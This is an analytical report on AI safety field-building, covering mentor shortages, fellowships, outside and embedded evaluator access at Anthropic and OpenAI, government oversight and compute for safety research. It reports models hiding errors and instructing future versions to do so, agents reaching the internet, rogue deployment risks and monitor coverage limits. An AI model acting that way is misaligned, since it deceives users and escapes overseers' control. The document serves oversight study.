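A newcomer usually applies to a training programme, completes it, works under an experienced researcher, and finally leads a team. The field has plenty of people in the early stages. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites acceptance rates of about 3 to 10% for the selective full-time programmes. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or just over 30 people.

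A spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, several times the number of technical researchers on the 2025 list. Some will have attended more than one programme, and others took short courses that don't prepare them for a research job, but the field still cannot be short of beginners.

The field is short of people to supervise junior researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of the largest training programmes, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. It found that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision. They put the most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust, and beginners can rarely offer either.

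This evidence is useful, but MATS Research chose the interviewees and reports its impressions rather than statistics. It also trains researchers, so it has an interest in arguing that training should expand. However, its main finding is more believable because it suggests that more beginners' courses would do little good. Some of the larger organisations did have enough supervisors but could not get management to approve new posts.

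A simple model shows how supervision limits growth. Suppose each mentor supervises k trainees, training takes d years, a share f of those who finish become mentors, and a share a of existing mentors leave each year. The number of mentors then grows each year by

g = (k · f)/d − a

The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. A field starts with 100 mentors, who have two trainees each. Training lasts four years, half of those who finish become mentors, and 5% of mentors leave each year. In one year, 50 of the 200 trainees finish and 25 of them become mentors, while 5 existing mentors leave. The number of mentors therefore grows by 20%, from 100 to 120. The table compares ways of changing this growth rate.

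| Change | Annual growth | Mentors after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 173 |
| Twice as many applicants | 20% | 173 |
| Recruit 20 outside mentors at the start | 20% | 207 |
| Shorten training from four years to three | 28% | 211 |
| Three trainees per mentor instead of two | 32.5% | 233 |
| Three-quarters of trainees become mentors instead of half | 32.5% | 233 |

Extra applicants don't increase the number of trainees, because every place is already full. They might let mentors choose better trainees, but only if mentors can tell who is better, and reading more applications takes time. Giving each mentor a third trainee looks as good as improving the training, but the gain disappears if trainees then get so little attention that only a third of them become mentors instead of half.

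In the model, a larger intake immediately produces more graduates, but new trainees would actually take years to finish. The results are therefore better for comparing options than for predicting numbers. Recruiting experienced people from outside is the only change in the table that gives the field more mentors immediately.

AI could make the shortage of supervisors worse. The managers MATS Research interviewed expect AI agents to reduce their need for junior staff on routine technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers also get more out of the agents because they recognise badly designed code, which juniors often accept. An employer may then sensibly hire one senior person instead of two juniors. But if every employer does this and each mentor in the example has only one trainee, growth falls from 20% to 7.5% a year, leaving fewer senior people to hire later.

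Employers most value "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question and keep a project to a sensible size without constant guidance. It seems to remain scarce even with AI, since METR's recent tests found that models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. MATS Research found that most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. It has not formally checked how accurate its similar predictions from 2024 were.

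### What fellowships add

MATS participants spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, and some continue for another 6 to 12 months. At the rates cleverhack gives, the stipend and computing power for the 12 weeks cost about $39,000 per person, excluding housing, meals and staff. By the programme's own count, 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation in the field.

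That is a good record, but it doesn't show how much the programme achieved, because MATS picks talented people who already want to work in the field, and many would have found a way in without it. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows go into safety work. If 50 of them would have done so anyway, the programme adds 30 people at $130,000 each. If 70 would have, it adds 10 at $390,000 each. Even the higher figure is less than a year's pay at the top of METR's range, so the programme could be worth its cost in either case.

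A better estimate would need a comparison group. MATS could choose by lottery among applicants it considers equally good, then ask both those it accepted and those it turned away two years later what they are doing and whom they supervise. Employers could help by saying who came second for each job, because if an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled a fellow's post, the fellowship has changed who does the work without adding a researcher.

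Fellowships also help employers decide whom to hire, because mentors see how someone works over three months, which is far better evidence than an interview. Some employers told MATS Research that three months is still too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. MATS Research suggests that each mentor write a standard evaluation covering qualities such as independence and research taste. This would take little effort and could save other employers much of the work of assessing the same qualities.

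The newer MATS Residency addresses the shortage more directly. It takes up to 30 researchers a year and pays them $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own projects for 6 to 24 months, with advisers from AI companies and government institutes. If half of a full intake went on to supervise two trainees each, they would supervise 30 trainees in total. But some residents will already be experienced enough to lead a team, so the residency may delay when they start mentoring.

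ARENA, a shorter course in London, teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment work in four or five weeks. Its full curriculum is free online, so people who don't get a place can study it themselves. The course helps engineers change field, but it can't teach judgement that takes years to develop.

### Universities

University groups introduce students to the field before they choose a career. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, the student groups AISST and MAIA held workshops in spring 2026 with speakers from Anthropic, METR and Google DeepMind, according to ZipRecruiter. Students who attend are probably interested in AI safety already, and attendance figures don't measure how many change their plans. A doctorate takes years, so someone who starts one now may finish after several generations of models have been replaced.

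Universities may contribute more through the people who already supervise research there. A professor of statistics or computer security who moves one project into AI safety brings experience in training students, and often a group of them. Recruiting such professors avoids the limit on mentors, at least if they learn enough about frontier models to choose useful questions. If 1% of the NeurIPS authors moved into safety research full time, they would add about 257 people, equal to over 40% of the 600 on the 2025 list.

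Location limits who can join training programmes. MATS, LASR Labs, ERA, ARENA and Astra all run theirs in the United States or Britain, but Carnegie found that 41% of the elite AI researchers in its sample work in China and 34% in the United States. A research grant to an existing university group would reach people who can't move to Berkeley or London.

### Experienced recruits from other fields

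Security engineers can start useful work sooner than most newcomers because containing an AI agent in a test requires many of the same skills as containing an intruder. Those with ten years' experience can often supervise others too. Recruiters have begun to look for such people. cleverhack's map includes M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Anthropic Residency, in which experienced technical leaders do paid research for six weeks to six months.

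Without a programme to move them into AI safety, senior security engineers would probably stay in ordinary security work. Recruiting one therefore more clearly adds a person to the field than training a student who was already applying for jobs there. It also takes the engineer away from other work, such as protecting hospitals against AI-assisted attacks. The move is easiest to justify when the engineer's new work protects many organisations, for example by preventing a model from escaping during training.

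Biologists face a larger change. A virologist can identify a dangerous mistake in a model's answer but may never have designed a test for a computer program. Pairing the virologist with a machine-learning engineer avoids the need to find one person with both skills, but the two need time to learn each other's vocabulary. The virologist doesn't have to change careers, because an evaluation team might need one for only a few weeks to write a threat model and check the scoring. The team could keep a list of specialists who have agreed to help at short notice.

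Policy work has a similar gap. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a legislature makes decisions, and MATS Research found that they learn this mainly by working in government. Former officials could teach them this and learn from them how to read an evaluation.

### Moving engineers within a company

A company can add safety staff fastest by reassigning engineers it already employs. MATS Research distinguishes safety researchers, who test new ideas, from implementation engineers, who build those ideas into products. The engineers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill most of these engineering jobs from their own workforce, because outsiders cannot practise on the companies' systems. Glass.ai counts about 119 safety staff at Anthropic, and a company with that many could almost double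 the number by moving 100 product engineers to safety work.

Engineers who know the company's systems are well suited to much of the work that followed the 2026 incidents, such as controlling network access, extending monitoring and rehearsing shutdowns. They are less suited to deciding whether a model is hiding its reasoning, which takes research experience. They also need supervision. If the company has 20 people who can lead safety projects, adding 100 engineers gives each leader five more people to supervise.

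If these engineers had stayed in their old jobs, they would mostly have kept building products or more capable models. Moving them can therefore both shorten the response time and slow development, which no fellowship does. Development slows less if they worked on products that have little to do with new capabilities, and it doesn't slow at all if the company hires replacements.

Managers can also reverse the transfer as quickly as they made it, for example when a competitor releases a better model. A company that announces a transfer should therefore report a year later how many of the engineers still work on safety, what they have built, and whether others have taken over their old jobs.

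## What outside and government researchers are allowed to see

Even a skilled evaluator can study only what a developer agrees, or has, to show, and this determines which questions the evaluator can answer.

### Five levels of access

The access companies have granted so far falls into roughly five levels, which don't have to come in order. For example, an evaluator might see training records without being free to talk to staff.

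| Level | What researchers see | What they can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released model, with its filters on | What an ordinary user can get from it | Its full ability |
| Special access to models | Unreleased or unfiltered models; raw chains of thought | What it can do, and what it writes while reasoning | Why it behaves as it does |
| Company documents | Unredacted risk reports; internal test results | Whether the company's argument follows from its evidence | What the company left out |
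| Training records | Checkpoints, training tasks and scores | Whether training rewarded misconduct, and when it began | How the model behaves when staff use it |
| Internal data and staff | Monitoring logs; conversations with employees | What has already gone wrong, and who noticed | What nobody at the company noticed |

Researchers can find jailbreaks and compare products with public access, but they need special access to test a model before release or without its filters. Access to raw chains of thought matters because users often see only a summary, which may leave out the model's mention that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of its models as a way to confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. But such tests rarely explain where a model's behaviour came from.

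Reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's argument by reading its documents, but they need other evidence to find out whether the conclusion is true anyway. METR (2026), for example, would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research if METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR also had other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

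METR reviewed both the original report and the changes Anthropic planned to make. It did the same with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which it read unredacted (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews is good practice, because readers who saw only a review of the corrected version wouldn't learn which mistakes an outsider had to point out.

Training records can show how a fault arose. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user. Someone testing the finished model might notice that it hides errors, but they would need the training checkpoints and reward scores to learn when this started and whether the training algorithm rewarded it.

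By talking with staff, outside researchers learn about problems they would not know to ask about. OpenAI employees saw an agent get onto the internet in May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and an evaluator who had talked to them might have understood what this meant. Staff can also correct a company's official account, as happened in 2025 when METR asked Anthropic for details about training pressure on the chain of thought.

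### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published the results of an exercise that combined several of these levels at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asks whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. The exercise had five steps:

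1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR tested the models. It added evidence from public models, published research and a recent red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
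4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust, meaning hard for the company to find and shut down. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

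A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR marked a removal in the text only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that no company had removed anything else important to those conclusions.

The exercise examined whole companies at a set time. Most outside tests examine one model shortly before its release, which may be too late to catch risks that begin inside a company.

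### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working as embedded assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

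METR's team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The team may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. However, it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

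This arrangement is the highest of three tiers described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can publicly challenge them. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and near-employee access.

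### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI took a narrower approach a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors, each with its own task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. The team can see relevant code and data, look at reinforcement learning runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, and question versions of a model from different points in its training.

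Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work with a few models, including at least one that otherwise only OpenAI's employees can use. They will also read safety case documents and many records from past training and test runs.

METR's task is to look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits. thezvi reports that OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitors. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, will analyse training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

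The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control | Quality of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training |
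| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI chooses the staff | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with independent conclusions | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
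| Right to describe limits | May publicly dispute a redaction | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect |

The last row, assessors' right to say what they asked for and did not get, is easy to overlook. It at least lets readers judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion, and all three teams have some version of it.

### Whether six people are enough

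Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread.

Anthropic's monitor blocked at least 21,000 agent actions in August. If each took ten minutes to examine, reviewing them all would take at least 3,500 hours. A team of six people, working a total of about 1,000 hours a month, would need about three and a half months.

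They could examine a random sample instead. Reviewing about 385 cases would take only 64 hours, and would be enough to estimate a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence. But a sample that small could easily miss rare events. If five of the 21,000 blocked actions were serious attempts at sabotage, the sample would have only about a 9% chance of including at least one.

The team could start with the about 50 urgent cases that reach Anthropic's human reviewers each week. At two hours each, these would take a little under half of the team's time. However, the assessors would then be relying on the company's own system to decide which cases are urgent, and those decisions are one of the things they ought to check.

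Assessors can use AI to read the rest, with mixed results. After the Hugging Face intrusion, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The six people from Apollo will have four months, or about 500 person-days, compared with the earlier team's 18 on site.

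Krell is right that six people cannot vouch for a whole company, but they can test particular claims, such as how often a monitor misses planted misconduct, and say which areas they did not examine. John Strand, who owns another security company, told the same magazine that this was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. His view is compatible with Krell's if everyone treats the first reports as partial. Krell suggests watching whether Anthropic adds assessors as its models become more capable. That seems a good test, although METR would struggle to find the people.

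### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who would have "employee-like" access. The November agreements do not provide such access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be less extensive than METR had proposed.

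The clearest difference is in contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees with bad news. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

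Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is somewhat reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken. The rule works best when the assessor has enough access to check claims without the company's help, but Apollo's access covers only agreed topics. Apollo can at least disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

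OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge, and thezvi notes that it does not mention Altman's promise.

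The critics are right about the promise, but the agreements could still produce good evidence on the questions they cover. Apollo, for example, has access to the rewards and checkpoints it needs to find out whether training encouraged subversion. The agreements are much less suited to finding a problem that nobody thought to put in the contract, which a team with broad access might hear about in casual conversation.

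### Independence and access pull against each other

A company shares its secrets most readily with people it knows and trusts, and those people have the most to lose from a quarrel with it. Gyges (2026) makes this objection harshly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them.

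The complaint about social ties is partly valid, but strict accounting rules would exclude many of the few people able to do this work. Companies and evaluators can partly manage the problem by disclosing conflicts, and OpenAI's protocols include such disclosures and "cool off periods". It also helps if others can repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

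Withdrawal of access is harder to deal with, because neither disclosure nor good character prevents it. As long as access is voluntary, a company can end it or decline to renew it. Companies also choose their own assessors, which worries the experts NDTV cites.

Outside researchers can also have financial ties to the companies they study. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Goodfire's position is less clear. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi also says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's analysis may be very useful for making models safer, but it seems better to count it as help with research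 than as an independent check.

An unpaid assessor can still depend on a company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, and a team that hopes for a larger second project has a reason to avoid a dispute during the first. A fund that paid assessors for several years, whatever they found, would reduce the financial pressure, but they would still need the company to keep giving them access.

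### Who may publish

Evaluators' right to publish their findings matters as much as their access. Suppose they carry out ten reviews and three find serious problems. If companies can veto publication, the public may see only the seven favourable reports. Before Anthropic announced its tiers, it and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

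A company has legitimate reasons to ask for some control over what researchers publish. It may need time to repair a security flaw before anyone describes it publicly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period. The delay should have a fixed limit, or a slow repair could keep an awkward finding secret for months. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon should stay out of public reports.

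Redaction can remove a lot even when the company has no veto, as it did in the November assessment of research speed at Anthropic. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Transluce may study an internal-only model but can publish results only on released ones. Since many of the worrying incidents of 2026 involved internal models, the public could miss the most important findings. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly about disputes. The committee's members have influence over the company, but they are not outsiders.

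Secrecy also limits review inside the evaluating organisation. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This protects Anthropic's information, but it also keeps the evidence from some of the colleagues best able to spot a mistake in the team's work.

A second independent body could partly remedy this by reading the unredacted report and stating publicly whether the evidence supports it. A government institute would suit this role because it could handle secrets and would not depend on the company for its survival.

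### What governments can see

Britain's AISI has tested leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-6 Astra, mainly with the developers' cooperation. This access has given it much better evidence about the models' hacking ability than public use would. But relying on cooperation gives developers a say in what the institute sees and when.

The American institute has also relied on developers to volunteer. In February 2025 the institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

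Scale argues that this spares governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. It does save money, but Scale has a commercial interest in the argument. If developers choose which results to pass on, the government may also get too favorable a view of their models. An agency that leaves all the testing to contractors may lose the staff it needs to judge their work.

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and request access to source code. It can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't end this oversight the way it can end an arrangement with a voluntary assessor. The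 AI Office still needs people who know what to ask for and can understand what they receive.

In China, this work is spread over several bodies. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance runs a public set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a second version of the laboratory's framework for managing frontier risks. Public tests let researchers anywhere compare models, but they don't show what happened during a model's training.

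In 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes ran a joint exercise on testing agents. Such exercises help institutes check whether they get the same result from the same model, which matters if countries are to rely on each other's tests.

### How ready countries are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, makes a broader comparison. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Zeng Yi's teams in Beijing led the writing group. The top two grades mean that a country has relatively stable arrangements. For each of six areas, the table gives the share of ratings in those grades and the indicator on which the fewest countries reached them.

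| Area | Ratings in the top two grades | Weakest indicator | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to carry out policy | 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 of 24 |
| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
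| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limiting what deployed systems can do | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 of 24 |

Countries seem to find it easier to write rules than to check compliance. Two-thirds have stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 40% have them for red-teaming and safety audits. According to the report, progress in testing is uneven because it depends on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. High-income countries do better overall, though the sample includes 13 of them and only three countries from the two lowest income groups.

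Ratings based on public documents may miss confidential testing and may give credit for an office that does little in practice. The contributors include AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments regulate them. The percentages also give every country equal weight, although for frontier models a weak institute matters far more in a country that hosts a leading developer than in one that hosts none.

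A country without a leading developer will usually have little power to demand internal records. It can test released models, but it depends on warnings from abroad about anything that happens before release. Only 7 of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for exchanging such warnings.

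## Computing power and AI systems for safety research

Even researchers with full access to a model need computing power to run experiments on it. AI companies have far more of it than the outsiders who study their models, and they choose how much goes to safety. They can also use it to run AI agents that do research, which might ease the shortage of senior staff.

### What safety researchers use computing power for

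Safety researchers use computing power to test models, monitor them and train altered versions. They often need many training runs because the first method rarely works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train faults out of small models. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and each method took about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a powerful AI chip. The total was about 75 hours of chip time per fault, which a university could afford. The code is public and anyone can download the small models, so outsiders can repeat this part of the work.

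Outsiders can't repeat the part closest to real practice, in which an agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has that version. They also can't run experiments on large training runs. To find out whether different scoring would have stopped an OpenAI model from learning to cheat, a researcher would have to repeat the run with the new scoring, using OpenAI's training tasks and a huge number of chips. A small model would be cheaper to train but might never learn to cheat.

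OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI. One thousandth of that, $50 million, is about 70% of the roughly $71 million that METR recently secured for all its work. A $50 million grant would pay for many experiments, but outside researchers would still need access to unreleased models and training tasks.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

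In July 2023, OpenAI promised computing power to a new team, Superalignment, for research on aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders resigned. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total computing budget never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general. By that description, the team's budget would be a poor measure of whether the company kept the pledge.

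The pledge was also vague. Quartz, citing Fortune, reports that one person said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. The pledge also covered only the computing power secured so far, which soon becomes a small share of the total if a company grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so 20% of its 2023 capacity would be about 2% of its 2025 capacity. Under a better pledge, a company would commit a share of whatever computing power it has at the time, define what counts as safety research and let an outsider check the records.

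### What companies disclose now

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its initial public offering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing power in the first half of the year, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

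The best available figure for safety is still Anthropic's estimate that it took 6% of the company's research computing power in one week in July. Gan notes that this estimate rests on "best-effort labels". If the same share applied to everything Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use, safety would have received about $350 million in half a year, or 4% of all the company's computing power. This is a rough calculation, partly because the categories overlap. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

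Gan points out that the White House Accord of September 2026 does not set an amount of computing power for safety research.

### Gan's model of how to divide computing power

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much computing power a company should give to safety research, and when. Gan models one company from the point when AI can automate programming to the point when it outperforms the top human experts. Without intervention, this takes 18 months. The company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

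Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

Here K is total computing power, x is the share of it used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold as the models doing it improve. The pace of research is proportional to the square root of x, so halving x slows research to about 71% of its previous pace, and the company would finish about four months late.

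Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ · (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

Here s is the share of computing power for safety, and σ is the amount learned per month when that share is the usual 5%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff learn from the models they already run. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The monthly danger of losing control of AI permanently is

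λ = (h + k · dF/dt) · e^(−S)

In this formula, h is the danger of having a model at the current level for a month, k is the danger of each step to a higher level, and e^(−S) is the protection from safety knowledge. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A regulator then looks for the division of computing power that makes this probability as low as possible. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late. The best plan Gan found that takes computing power only from customers starts by giving safety research more than a third of the total, then returns its share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less early on, when models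 are weaker and less computing power is available.

Under this plan, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These are the same result, because H falls by about 49% in both cases. The starting probability is an input to the model, so the model provides no evidence about which starting probability is right.

The size of the reduction also depends on the calibration. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and sets σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40%. This assumes that safety research is productive. The table shows the results when Gan changes that assumption, under a simpler plan that gives safety research 14.5% of computing power throughout.

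| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe with 5% for safety | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Original assumptions | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense, so the percentages should not be used as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what a decision depends on. For example, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research harms customers less than taking it from customer services if capability research uses more than about 64% of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should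 take computing power for extra safety research from capability research. That conclusion is uncertain too, since the 73% includes free users and internal use, and the cut-off depends on how one values services to customers.

### AI agents that repair known faults

More computing power produces more safety research only if someone can use it well. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten faults in AI models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small model and shared its score with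 the other agents. It could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

The researchers scored each method on three to five tests of the fault. For each test they calculated

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root, so a method that achieved 60% on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average is 40%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

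The agents reduced all ten faults. For every fault, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 at the paper's rate of $4 an hour per agent, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Neither figure includes chips for training or the work of choosing and checking the tests.

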